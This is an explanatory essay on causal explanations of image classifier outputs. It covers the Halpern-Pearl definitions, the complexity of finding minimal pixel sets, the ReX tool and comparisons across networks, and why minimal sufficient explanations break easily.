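# Why minimal causal explanations of a classifier's output are fragile, and what partial explanations offer

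## What is a causal explanation of a classifier's output?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. An image classifier takes a photograph, stored as numbers for the colour and brightness of each pixel, and returns a class label such as "ladybug" or "wash basin". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which perform a long series of arithmetic operations with coefficients set by training on labelled examples. The network computes a confidence score for every class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show a photograph that ResNet50, a standard network, labels "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46. The rest of the score is spread over hundreds of other classes, none of which scores higher.

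A causal explanation of a classifier's output is, roughly, a part of the input that is enough on its own to produce the label and contains nothing superfluous. Researchers can find one by altering the picture and observing what happens to the label, without access to the network's coefficients. Nobody can work out the reason for a label by reading millions of coefficients, and people outside the company that built the network often can't see them, because many networks, particularly in healthcare, are proprietary (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026, *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*). A precise definition must also specify what happens to the rest of the picture when we test whether a part is enough on its own.

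### Variables, contexts and interventions

The definition comes from the theory of actual causality, which the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl began to publish in 2001. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) separates general causal statements, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from statements about a particular event, such as "David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer". Actual causality concerns particular events, and so does the question "Why did the network label this photograph a ladybug?"

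The theory describes a situation with a causal model, M, made of variables and equations. Factors outside the model fix the values of the exogenous variables, and the equations compute the values of the endogenous ones. A context, u, assigns a value to each exogenous variable. If the equations contain no loops, the context determines the values of all the endogenous variables. An intervention, written X ← x, replaces the equation for X with the constant x. This can change the variables that depend on X, but not those that X depends on. The formula (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x]φ means that, in model M and context u, the statement φ would be true if X were set to x.

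A classifier fits this scheme with two layers. The first layer is the pixels, whose values come from outside the model. The second is a single output variable, O, and the entire network is the equation for O. A context is then a picture. The part of the context that matters when testing an explanation is everything outside the explanation, such as the background behind the chosen pixels.

Anyone with access to a neural network can intervene on its input by changing forty pixels and running it again, whereas nobody can rerun David's life without the cigarettes. Rosenberg and Glymour, in *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's book of the same title, describe theories of actual causation as guides for circumstances where almost everything else is known. A classifier comes closer to that condition than most accidents or crimes do.

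### What makes something an actual cause

The starting point is the but-for test that lawyers use, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The test fails when there is a backup cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet most people would say that Suzy broke it.

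Halpern's remedy is to apply the but-for test while holding some other facts fixed as they actually were. Billy's rock never hit the intact bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock did hit the bottle, and no fact we could hold fixed would save the bottle if we removed his throw.

In full, X = x (one or more variables with their values) is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

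- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. Both the cause and the effect actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, whose actual values in u are w, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. Changing X while holding W at its actual values would have undone φ.
- **AC3.** No strict subset of X satisfies AC2. Without this clause, Halpern notes, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

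When W is empty, AC2 is the plain but-for test. Freezing the variables in W gives the right answer about Suzy, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) gives a more general reason for doing it. Gender might affect a loan decision both through salary and through prejudice about how reliably applicants repay. A lender might regard only the first route as legitimate. Freezing perceived reliability at its actual value and then changing gender isolates the effect that runs through salary.

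Under AC3, a cause can have several parts, none of which is a cause by itself. Suppose that lightning strikes a dry forest, an arsonist drops a match in it, and either would have burned it down. Removing only the lightning or only the match changes nothing, so neither is an actual cause by itself. The pair is the cause, and the lightning and the match are each part of it. This matters for images because they often contain the same kind of redundancy. For example, a cat's face and its paws may each be enough for the classifier to output "cat".

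Earlier versions of the definition also allowed the test to set W to values it never had, such as Billy not throwing. Halpern's 2015 version, the modified definition, forbids this, and the work on image classifiers uses that version. Halpern thinks no convincing argument could show that any definition of causation is the right one, and that the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

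### From cause to explanation

An actual cause is defined relative to a single context, but an explanation also depends on what the person asking already knows. In an example that Halpern and Pass repeat from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, Mr Johansson's years of work in asbestos manufacturing explain his lung cancer, but not to someone who already knew about the job. Halpern and Pearl therefore defined an explanation as a fact that the person does not know for certain and that would be an actual cause if true, whichever of the remaining possible contexts is the real one.

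Those remaining possibilities become a set of contexts, K. In the version of Halpern's definition that Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply to neural networks, X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K if:

- **EX1, causal part.** In every context in K where X = x and φ are both true, at least one element of X = x belongs to an actual cause of φ. The other members of that cause may lie outside X.
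- **EX1, sufficiency.** (M, u′) ⊨ [X ← x]φ for every context u′ in K. Setting X to x brings about φ throughout K, including in contexts where X really had some other value.
- **EX2, minimality.** No strict subset of X satisfies both parts of EX1.
- **EX3, possibility.** X = x and φ are both true in at least one context in K.

Few explanations of a real network satisfy EX1 in every context, and a partial explanation satisfies it in a measured share of contexts. In EX2, "minimal" means that no strict subset of X satisfies EX1, though a different set with fewer elements may still do so. A minimum explanation has the fewest elements of any set that satisfies EX1.

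Chockler and Halpern use a small election to show how the clauses fit together. Three voters, A, B and C, each decide independently whether to vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. The candidate wins. Is A's vote an explanation? Let K contain all eight combinations of voting and abstaining. Sufficiency holds, since the candidate wins in all eight once A votes. Minimality holds as well, because the only thing smaller than A's vote is no vote at all, which does not guarantee a win. The causal part takes more checking. A votes in four of the eight contexts, and the actual cause of the win differs among them:

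| Who votes | Actual cause of the win | Includes A's vote? |
|---|---|---|
| A only | A's vote | Yes |
| A and B | A's and B's votes together | Yes |
| A and C | A's and C's votes together | Yes |
| A, B and C | All three votes together | Yes |

When two people vote for the candidate, the candidate loses only if both change their minds, so the cause is the pair of votes. A's vote is always part of the cause, which is enough to meet the causal part of the definition. A's vote is therefore an explanation of the win, as are B's and C's.

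The example is meant to challenge a rival definition. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, applied Halpern's framework to machine learning but made the causal clause stricter. They require that, in each context, some subset of the explanation be an actual cause by itself. A's vote fails that test if B votes too. The only explanation left is that all three voted, which is odd because one vote would have decided the election. The difference is substantial for images. A cat's ears and nose might be enough for the label "cat", and so might the tail and hind paws. Halpern's definition treats these as two explanations of the label, whereas Chockler and Halpern argue that the stricter definition would accept only their combination.

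Philosophers have not settled on this or any other account of explanation. Borner, in a doctoral dissertation on inference to the best explanation, starts from this account because it is among the most precise available, then argues that it has several inadequacies and needs replacing. Its precision is a large part of its appeal for classifiers, because a program can test each of its clauses.

### The masked picture

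Researchers can't place a patch of ladybug on every possible picture, so they use a simpler model. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues give each pixel a variable that is 1 if the pixel keeps its original colour and 0 if it takes a masking value, such as black or grey, that represents absence. The output variable O is 1 if the partly masked picture gets the same label as the original, and 0 otherwise. The two most important contexts are u₁, where every pixel is visible, and u₀, where every pixel is masked.

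A set of pixels, V, is then an explanation of the label if (M, u₀) ⊨ [V = 1](O = 1) and no strict subset of V has this property. That is, V is a minimal set of pixels that restores the original label when all other pixels are masked. If the network gives the original label even to a fully masked picture, the explanation is the empty set.

The definition no longer has a clause about causes, but it is still linked to actual causality. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues prove that V is an explanation in this sense exactly when masking V is an actual cause, in the blank picture, of the label's absence (assuming that the blank picture gets some other label). Halpern's sufficiency clause must hold in every context in K, but here K contains only one. They chose this deliberately. In their judgement, requiring the same label whatever the other pixels look like, which is the idea behind what logicians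 call an abductive explanation, gives much less intuitive results on images.

The same model yields two further notions, which Kelly and Chockler set beside the first:

- A **sufficient explanation** is the set just described: keep it, mask the rest, and the label stays.
- A **necessary explanation** is a minimal set with the opposite property: mask it, keep the rest, and the label changes.
- A **complete explanation** is both sufficient and necessary, with no strict subset that is both.

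A toy classifier from Mothilal and Tan illustrates the differences between sufficient, necessary and complete explanations. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. Take the input where all three are 1, which gives a total of 0.6, and let 0 be the masking value. Keeping only x₁ and x₂ gives exactly 0.5, so that pair is a sufficient explanation, and so is x₁ with x₃. No single input is sufficient. Masking x₁ alone lowers the total to 0.2, so x₁ is a necessary explanation. Masking x₂ and x₃ together lowers it to 0.4, so that pair is also a necessary explanation, even though keeping only those two gives just 0.2. The complete explanations are x₁ with x₂ and x₁ with x₃.

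The sufficient and complete sets coincide in this toy example, but they can differ greatly in a real network. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that ResNet50 labels "wash basin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small sufficient explanation keeps the label, but with a confidence of 0.04. The complete explanation has a confidence of 0.757, higher than the whole photograph, and masking its pixels changes the label to "toilet seat". They had to keep 82% of the image to reproduce the original confidence of 0.6.

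A score of 0.04 is enough under the bare definition because "wash basin" only has to be the top-scoring class, however low its score. Kelly and Chockler therefore add an optional confidence threshold γ (δ in their notation), the fraction of the original confidence that an explanation has to keep. With γ = 0.5, a sufficient explanation of the wash basin would need a score of at least 0.3, so the one that scored 0.04 would not qualify.

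### Why sufficiency and minimality can be enough

Dropping the causal clause seems unjustified, because a sufficient condition need not be a cause. Chockler and Halpern give an example in which A copies B, and C is 1 whenever A or B is 1. Suppose all three are 1. Setting A to 1 guarantees that C is 1, so A = 1 is sufficient, and it is minimal. But setting A to 0 leaves C at 1 as long as B is 1, whereas setting B to 0 also makes A 0, and so C becomes 0. B = 1 is therefore the whole cause of C = 1, and A = 1 is not part of any cause.

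Their Theorem 1 states when this cannot happen. Applied to a classifier, it has five assumptions:

1. The pixels are causally independent, so that setting some of them leaves the others unchanged.
2. Every combination of pixel values occurs in some context.
3. The pixels include everything that directly determines the output.
4. Some combination of pixel values would give a different label.
5. The explanation consists of pixels.

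Under these conditions, a set of pixels satisfies the causal clause whenever it has its stated values in the picture, guarantees the label in all contexts and is minimal.

By assumption 4, some changes to the original picture would change its label. Let Y be a smallest set of pixels whose change does this. Y must overlap with the explanation, X. If it did not, every pixel of X would keep its original value in the changed picture. That picture is a possible context by assumption 2, and X guarantees the label in all contexts, so the label would not have changed. Y is also an actual cause, because it is as small as possible and, since the pixels are independent, holding some of the others fixed would not allow a smaller set to change the label. So some pixel of X belongs to an actual cause.

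The argument relies on sufficiency in all contexts, including the altered picture constructed in the proof. Testing a set of pixels on a single masked background does not establish sufficiency in all of them. Chockler and Halpern add that the theorem has no obvious counterpart for partial explanations, because the causal and sufficiency clauses may then hold in different contexts.

### Are pixels really independent?

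Chockler and Halpern write that Assumption 1 is generally not true of real images. For example, if one group of pixels shows a cat's ear, a group below it should show an eye. They adopt the assumption anyway because it greatly simplifies the extraction of explanations. They also describe a violation in which two pixels are coupled, so that turning on the first turns off the second. The but-for test fails here in the same way as in the Suzy and Billy example. Chockler and Halpern say that no existing approach handles such structure, and they leave it to future research.

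Chockler, Kelly and colleagues defend the assumption as accurate for images, not just convenient. Painting over a cat's ear in an image file doesn't change the eye, and a photograph with a coloured patch on it is still a valid input. Ears and eyes go together because of how cats are built, but in the data that connection is only a correlation. The researchers allow for exceptions, such as concept bottleneck models, which are networks designed to recognise named concepts first and then classify from those.

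The two positions concern different systems, so they conflict less than they seem to. The defence seems right if the question is which numbers in the file make this network produce this label, because the file contains no mechanism that connects one pixel to another. The ear and the eye matter once someone wants to read the answer as a statement about cats.

The defence is much weaker for other kinds of input, where assuming independence can change which causes a method reports. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) describes a network that rates loan applicants on facts such as income, expenses and cashflow. High expenses can push cashflow below zero. A method that treats the facts as independent may change the cashflow entry directly and so miss the expenses behind it. In a case study on the US food assistance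 programme SNAP, ignoring such dependencies more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious relative to the causal graph that the paper assumed. The paper's method handles graphs of around 30 yes-or-no variables, far fewer than the number of pixels in a photograph.

### Sufficient for the network, not for the reader

The definitions above do not require an explanation to help anyone understand, as the word implies in ordinary speech. A scatter of pixels that looks like noise to a person is a sufficient explanation if it restores the label and includes no unnecessary pixels. Kelly and Chockler say that they do not mean to present causal explanations as more interpretable than other kinds. Networks are trained to reduce their errors, and the cues that help them do so need not be ones that people use.

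This makes a strange-looking explanation hard to interpret. Chockler and Halpern suggest that an explanation that does not make sense may be a sign of a problem with the system. It may also correctly identify a cue that works well and that no person would have thought of. The definition cannot be used to distinguish these cases, because it requires only that the pixels were enough for the network to produce its output in the contexts that someone checked.

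## How are minimal explanations found, and how small are they?

Checking whether a set of pixels restores a label takes one run of the network. Finding a minimal set is much harder, because there are so many candidates. ResNet50 normally takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and those pixels have 2^50,176 subsets, a number with more than 15,000 digits. An algorithm might avoid checking most of them, but results from complexity theory suggest that no fast algorithm can do so reliably.

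### Why exact search is infeasible

In complexity theory, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and co-NP is the class where every "no" answer has one. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists doubt that fast algorithms exist for NP-complete or co-NP-complete problems.

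Chockler, Kelly and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set of pixels is an explanation, with a single masking value, is co-NP-complete if a run of the network counts as a quick step. The problem is in co-NP because a "no" is easy to demonstrate, either by showing that the set fails to restore the label or by producing a smaller subset that restores it.

The proof that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP starts from a logical formula φ with n true-or-false variables. Deciding whether φ can never be true is a standard co-NP-complete problem. The proof uses a toy classifier with n pixels, one for each variable, where a visible pixel stands for "true". The classifier outputs 1 if φ is true and at least one pixel is masked, or if φ is false and every pixel is visible. If φ can never be true, only the full picture gives 1, so the set of all pixels is an explanation. If some assignment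 makes φ true, either the full picture gives 0 or a smaller set gives 1, so the set of all pixels is not an explanation. A fast test for explanations would therefore also be a fast test for formulas that can never be true.

Some papers give a different class, DP, for what looks like the same problem, but that result applies to an earlier definition of explanation. *Complexity Results for Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (Eiter and Lukasiewicz, 2002) uses Halpern and Pearl's original definition, in which an explanation must be a cause in every context where it holds. It shows that recognising such an explanation is DP-complete when every variable has two values, and harder when variables can have more. DP is the class of problems that combine an NP problem with a co-NP problem. Here, proving that something is a cause can require a search for the right other variables to change,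 which is an NP problem, and proving minimality is a co-NP problem.

Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) applied the DP result to pixels in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, on the grounds that the two definitions were equivalent. The 2026 proof replaces that result. One run of the network is enough to check whether a set of pixels is sufficient, so the problem has no NP part and only the check for minimality is hard. Halpern also proved a DP-completeness result for actual causes under the 2015 definition, but that proof requires variables that depend on one another, and the pixels in this model are not connected in that way.

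A minimum explanation, the smallest of all, is also hard to compute. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that, for a fixed masking value, finding a minimum sufficient set is NP-complete in networks of ReLU units, a common type that replaces negative numbers with zero. Even finding a set guaranteed to be at most n^(1−ε) times the minimum size, where n is the number of features and ε is any positive number, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP. This guarantee is very weak, since even the whole picture is at most n times the minimum size.

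The problem gets harder again if a set must keep the label whatever values the other features take. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that finding the smallest such set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks of stacked layers. Such problems would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. Even checking one candidate set is co-NP-complete, whereas checking it with a single masking value takes one run of the classifier.

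These are all worst-case results, and a typical photograph may be much easier. But they explain why simple shortcuts come without guarantees. An obvious shortcut is to delete pixels one at a time for as long as the label stays the same. Suppose that pixels A, B and C together restore the label, and so does A alone, but no pair does. The shortcut then stops at all three, although A would have been enough.

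This can't happen with a monotonic classifier, where adding more of the original picture to a sufficient set never changes the label. Kelly and Chockler show that image classifiers are not monotonic. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) explain that one-at-a-time deletion can fail because monotonicity is missing. They also consider explanations that must keep the label on a required share of backgrounds from a fixed dataset. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can find even a minimal set of this kind for a single neural network prediction in polynomial time, the usual standard for "fast".

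### How ReX searches

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues therefore settle for an approximation. Their open-source tool, ReX, needs only the network's labels, and it works as follows:

1. ReX splits the picture at random into four rectangular regions.
2. It masks the regions in every combination. Leaving out the fully masked picture, there are 15 combinations, one of which is the original. It runs the network on the other 14 and records which ones keep the label.
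3. It gives each region a responsibility score, which is 1 divided by the number of regions in the smallest explanation that includes it. A region that restores the label alone scores 1. Two regions that only work together score ½ each.
4. It splits the regions of a successful combination into four again, and repeats steps 2 and 3 on the smaller pieces. If the combination has two regions, ReX leaves one visible while it splits the other, and then swaps them. By default it follows only the smallest successful combination.
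5. It stops splitting when a region has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four pieces have the same score.
6. It starts again from a new random split, 20 times by default. It shares each region's score equally among the region's pixels and averages the results into a map of the whole picture.
7. It ranks the pixels by score. Starting from a fully masked picture, it restores them in order until the original label returns. The restored pixels are the explanation.

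The repetition in step 6 matters because a single split can be uninformative. If the important part of the picture is in the exact centre, all four quadrants will seem equally important. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues illustrate this step with a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle. After one round the map is crude. With more rounds it develops two peaks, one on each side of the person. After 100 rounds the strongest peak is around the rear tyre, which is enough by itself for the classifier to label the picture "bus".

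The score in step 3 follows the formal definition in the ReX paper, but the paper's description of the algorithm uses another formula, carried over from the 2021 version. That formula gives a region a score of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other regions that ReX must mask before the label depends on that region. The two scores can differ, for example when region A restores the label alone and regions B and C restore it together. The definition then gives A a score of 1 and B and C ½ each, while the second formula gives all three ½.

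ReX is fast because it ignores most of the picture. The number of runs grows at most linearly with the number of pixels, and Chockler, Kelly and colleagues report that an explanation took about six seconds in their tests. This speed depends on the assumption that the most important pixels lie in the most important regions, which would fail if a crucial pixel were surrounded by irrelevant ones. The researchers accept that this could happen, especially in images altered to fool a network, but say they do not see it in practice.

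### Sufficient, but only approximately minimal

The final step guarantees sufficiency, because ReX stops only when the network has returned the original label. The guarantee holds only for the masking value that ReX used, which is 0 by default.

ReX does not guarantee that its explanation is minimal. It checks that the label was absent at each earlier point in the ranking, but it does not check other subsets, so a pixel added early may be unnecessary by the end. The ranking is an estimate because computing exact responsibility is also intractable.

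Chockler, Kelly and colleagues write that the results are very close to minimal on real images, with an average size of 3% to 5% of the image. Their tables support that range for two of the three networks they tested, but on the third, a vision transformer (ViT), the averages for the different datasets run from 14% to 22%. A small set shows only that the minimum is no larger than that set, and nobody knows how much smaller the minimum is.

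Bassan, Eliav and Gur propose avoiding the search by training a network to output a set of features along with its label. During training, the network also receives a copy of the input with everything outside that set masked. The training penalises wrong labels, labels that change on the masked input, and large sets. They report small sets and similar accuracy, with much less computation per explanation. Because the network has to be trained this way, the method can't explain an existing one, such as a network that a hospital has already bought.

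### Comparing ReX with other tools

Without a known minimum, researchers compare tools with each other. Two common alternatives are LIME, which divides a picture into segments and fits a simple model to the effects of hiding them, and Grad-CAM, which uses information from inside the network to make a rough map of important areas. RISE scores pixels by hiding random parts of the picture. None of these produces a minimal sufficient set, so Chockler, Kelly and colleagues took each tool's ranking of the pixels and applied ReX's final step to it. On images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the average sizes were:

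| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |

Kelly and Chockler ran a similar comparison on ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t, using three datasets. On average, ReX needed 2,173 pixels, about 4% of the image, and LIME needed 7,037, about 14%. Grad-CAM ranged from 2,561 pixels (about 5%) on ResNet50 to 30,465 (about 61%) on Swin_t. Kelly and Chockler attribute this variation to the way such maps depend on a network's architecture. Grad-CAM relies on a network's last convolutional layer, a component typical of older designs, while the two networks on which it did badly, Swin_t and ViT, are both transformers.

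Kelly and Chockler add that ReX and LIME don't have this problem. That seems too strong for ReX. Its average in the table above is about five times as large on ViT as on ResNet50, though it is still the smallest average in every column.

The comparison also favours ReX to some extent, because its developers chose the measure and ReX is the only tool of the four designed to do well on it. ReX was much better at finding the few pixels that are enough to produce the label, but its advantage nearly vanished when Kelly and Chockler looked for complete explanations, which must also reproduce the network's original confidence. These took up about 53% of the image with ReX, 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM.

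### Fifteen models, one thousand images

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of tool. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran ReX with identical settings on 1,000 ImageNet images and 15 networks, three from each of five architectures. They had correct labels for half of the images, which let them compare right and wrong classifications. The ranges below cover the three networks of each architecture.

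| Architecture | Average size | When correct | When wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext-V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 4.8–7.5% | 6.1–12.2% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 5.2–6.8% | 6.5–9.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 9.8–15.4% | 11.1–17.0% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet152 | 13.4–14.4% | 13.0–13.7% | 15.5–18.7% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 22.4–24.6% | 26.1–27.1% | 80.0–84.0% |

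The largest average set size for an Inception network was five times the smallest for a ConvNext network on the same pictures. Differences between architectures were statistically significant, and so were differences between networks of the same architecture, except for Inception. Size does not simply follow accuracy, since the most accurate of the 15 networks, a ViT, had an average set size of 9.9%, about twice the smallest average.

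All 15 networks had larger sets for images they got wrong. After adjusting for differences in accuracy between networks, Kelly and colleagues put the increase at 2.6 percentage points of the image. They suggest that an unusually large set could signal that a label may be wrong, but say the effect is small and may have limited practical value. The difference probably wouldn't identify many individual mistakes, because set sizes vary a lot between images. In the ReX tests on ResNet50, the standard deviation on ImageNet was 3.5 points.

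The differences between architectures are harder to interpret. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, where a network has learned details of its training pictures that do not generalise. They call the large networks "myopic" and worry about their use in settings such as healthcare. They also offer a more favourable interpretation, that a network with small sets may be good at coping with blank areas. Almost every picture that ReX tests is unlike anything in the training data, because most of it is blank. Inception's large sets may show that it copes badly with this. On this view, the size of a set partly measures how the network reacts to masking. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that other masking values might affect the networks differently, but they tested only one.

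### What small sets are good for

The main argument for small sets is that they leave out pixels that the classification did not require. If a tool highlights 60% of a photograph, most of the highlighted pixels may be irrelevant, and a reader can't tell which. A set of 4% is much more specific, and tests on the network have shown that those pixels are enough to produce the same classification.

Minimal explanations can reveal that a network can classify an image without features that a person would consider essential. Kelly and colleagues show a photograph of a grey fox that the best network of each architecture labelled "hyena". A person might recognise the fox by its tail, which has a black stripe and a black tip. The minimal sets for "hyena" cluster around the middle and rear of the body, and none includes the tail.

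Small sets can also expose shortcuts, which are cues that accompany an object in the training pictures without being part of it. If a few background pixels are enough for the label, the network does not need the object. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues measured how much of each explanation fell inside a hand-drawn outline of the object. For ResNet50 on the PASCAL VOC dataset, the figure was 64% for ReX, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM and 30% for LIME. About a third of the average ReX explanation was therefore outside the object. Some of those pixels may be shortcuts and others may be left over from an imperfect search, but the measurement can't distinguish between them.

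Kelly and colleagues caution that the network's confidence in a sufficient set is sometimes very low, as it was for the wash basin. They leave open whether a result should not count if the confidence is below some level.

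## Why does a minimal explanation break so easily?

A minimal explanation produces the original label when everything around it is masked, but often fails to when something else replaces the mask. This happens for three separate reasons. Removing every unnecessary feature leaves a set that only just produces the label, other parts of the same picture may count against the label, and the definition requires the set to produce the label on only one background. These effects are hard to tell apart in a real photograph, so it helps to start with a classifier small enough to check by hand.

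### Sets that only just suffice

Suppose a classifier has five features, A to E, with weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each feature has the value +1 or −1, or 0 if we mask it. The classifier multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and outputs "positive" if the total is at least 8. Our input has +1 for every feature, so it scores 15.

If we keep some features and mask the rest, the score is the sum of the weights we kept. Five sets reach 8 and contain nothing superfluous:

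| Minimal set | Score | Margin above 8 | Smallest weight in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| A, C | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| A, D, E | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, D | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| B, C, E | 8 | 0 | 1 |

AB and AC are also minimum explanations, because no single feature reaches 8.

Now keep A and B at +1, leave D and E masked, and set C to −1 instead of masking it. The score drops from 9 to 6 and the class flips. Setting only D to −1 also flips it, with a score of 7, while setting only E to −1 leaves exactly 8. (Counting the settings in which AB keeps the class gives one of its goodness scores.)

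The small margins in the table follow from minimality. Let c_j be the contribution of feature j, meaning its weight times its value, let T be the threshold, and let S be a minimal set. The margin is

m(S) = Σ_{j∈S} c_j − T.

S is sufficient, so m(S) is at least 0. S is also minimal, so it must fail if we mask any one member j. Masking j lowers the score by c_j, which means that m(S) − c_j is below 0. This is true of every member, so

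0 ≤ m(S) < min_{j∈S} c_j.

The margin is always smaller than the smallest contribution in the set, so a feature outside the set can flip the class if it can lower the score by as much as the weakest member raises it. A smaller effect may also be enough. C can lower the score by only 3, less than B's contribution of 4, but this still flips the class because AB has a margin of 1.

The argument needs a sum, but the terms don't have to be weights times values. It also covers neural additive models, which compute each feature's contribution with a small network and add the contributions together, provided that c_j is the change in feature j's contribution when its masked value is replaced by its actual one. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes "subset-minimal" explanations of these models from "cardinally-minimal" ones, which correspond to minimal and minimum explanations.

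The number of features in a set is a poor guide to its margin. ADE has three features and a margin of 0, and setting either B or C to −1 breaks it. ABC also has three features, but it scores 12. D and E can lower that by at most 3, so ABC keeps the class whatever values they take. Yet ABC isn't a minimal explanation on a masked background, because A and B alone are enough there.

Minimality is meant to remove irrelevant features, but here it removes C, which is redundant but still contributes 3 to the original score. A and B are enough without C as long as nothing counts against them, but when D turns negative, they need C as well.

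Philosophers have questioned minimality on similar grounds. In an example from *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), two roommates both drank the milk, and either of them would have finished it alone. Naming one roommate is enough to explain why the milk is gone. But if longer messages carry no extra penalty, the paper's scoring rule ranks the explanation that names both higher. The paper also cites psychological studies in which people often preferred explanations with more causal mechanisms, though it grants that more minimal explanations often seem better.

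### Thin margins in real networks

A deep network isn't additive, but part of the argument still applies. The original class's lead is the difference between its score and that of its closest rival. Masking any one pixel in a minimal set must change the label, so the lead can't be larger than the amount by which masking that pixel reduces it. The comparison with pixels outside the set no longer holds, because in a deep network a pixel's effect depends on which other pixels are visible.

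Chockler and colleagues designed ReX to stop restoring pixels as soon as the label returns, so it produces thin margins even when its sets aren't exactly minimal. Another class was ahead until the last pixel was restored. The label's final lead is therefore no larger than the change from restoring that one pixel, out of about 50,000 in the picture.

The washbasin photograph from Kelly and Chockler, where the confidence fell from 0.6 to 0.04, shows how small the top label's lead can become. Confidences add up to 1, so no other label can have scored more than 0.4 on the whole photograph, and the lead was at least 0.2. With only the sufficient pixels visible, the lead is at most 0.04, and it could be much smaller because the runner-up could have scored anywhere from about 0.001 to just under 0.04.

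The same thing happens with other photographs. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) ran ReX on 150 ImageNet photographs with several values of the confidence threshold γ. For ResNet50 with a masking value of zero, the average explanation took up 2.91% of the image with no threshold, 3.95% when it had to keep a tenth of the original confidence, and 10.97% when it had to keep nine tenths. The increase from 2.91% to 3.95% can only come from photographs where the explanation found without a threshold kept less than a tenth of the confidence, as in the washbasin case.

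The problem is more common in some networks than in others. For EfficientNet-V2, requiring a tenth of the confidence raised the average explanation size only from 9.31% to 9.50%, so few of its explanations can have had less confidence than that. They were also more than three times as large to begin with.

### Parts of the picture that count against the label

AB failed because C took a value it did not have in the original input. Restoring C to its original value would only have raised the score, since every feature of that input supports the class. With photographs, however, restoring more of the original can also change the label.

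Kelly and Chockler demonstrate this with ResNet50 and the ladybug photograph. They found a set of pixels sufficient for the label "ladybug" and then restored a few more, which changed the label to "adolescent newt (eft)". They give the number of added pixels as 10 in the figure caption and 20 in the text, but even 20 would be only 0.04% of a 224 by 224 pixel picture. With all the pixels restored, the label is "ladybug" again.

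A monotonic classifier could not behave like this, but a non-monotonic classifier can be simple. All it takes is one part of the picture that counts against the label and another that compensates for it. Suppose a picture has three parts, P, Q and R, which contribute +10, −12 and +12 to the score for a class, and the threshold is 1. The whole picture scores 10 and gets the label. P alone also scores 10, which is 9 above the threshold, so it is a sufficient explanation. Restoring Q lowers the score to −2, and the label disappears. Restoring R as well raises the score to 10 again, and the label returns.

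Chockler and colleagues have evidence that photographs contain such parts. They restored pixels in order of responsibility and tracked the network's confidence as a multiple of its confidence in the whole photograph. For ResNet50, the average during restoration was 1.11 on ImageNet and 1.22 on PASCAL VOC, so its confidence was higher, on average, for partly restored photographs than for complete ones. They attribute this to pixels that reduce confidence, which an accurate ranking restores last. The ImageNet averages for the other two networks were below 1 (0.69 for ViT and 0.88 for ConvNext), which neither indicates such pixels nor rules them out.

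Whether a pixel counts for or against a label can also depend on which other pixels are visible. In the washbasin photograph, Kelly and Chockler started from the complete explanation, which ResNet50 classified with higher confidence than the whole photograph, and added pixels until the two confidences matched. The added pixels lowered the confidence, but ResNet50 also labels them "wash basin" when they are the only pixels visible.

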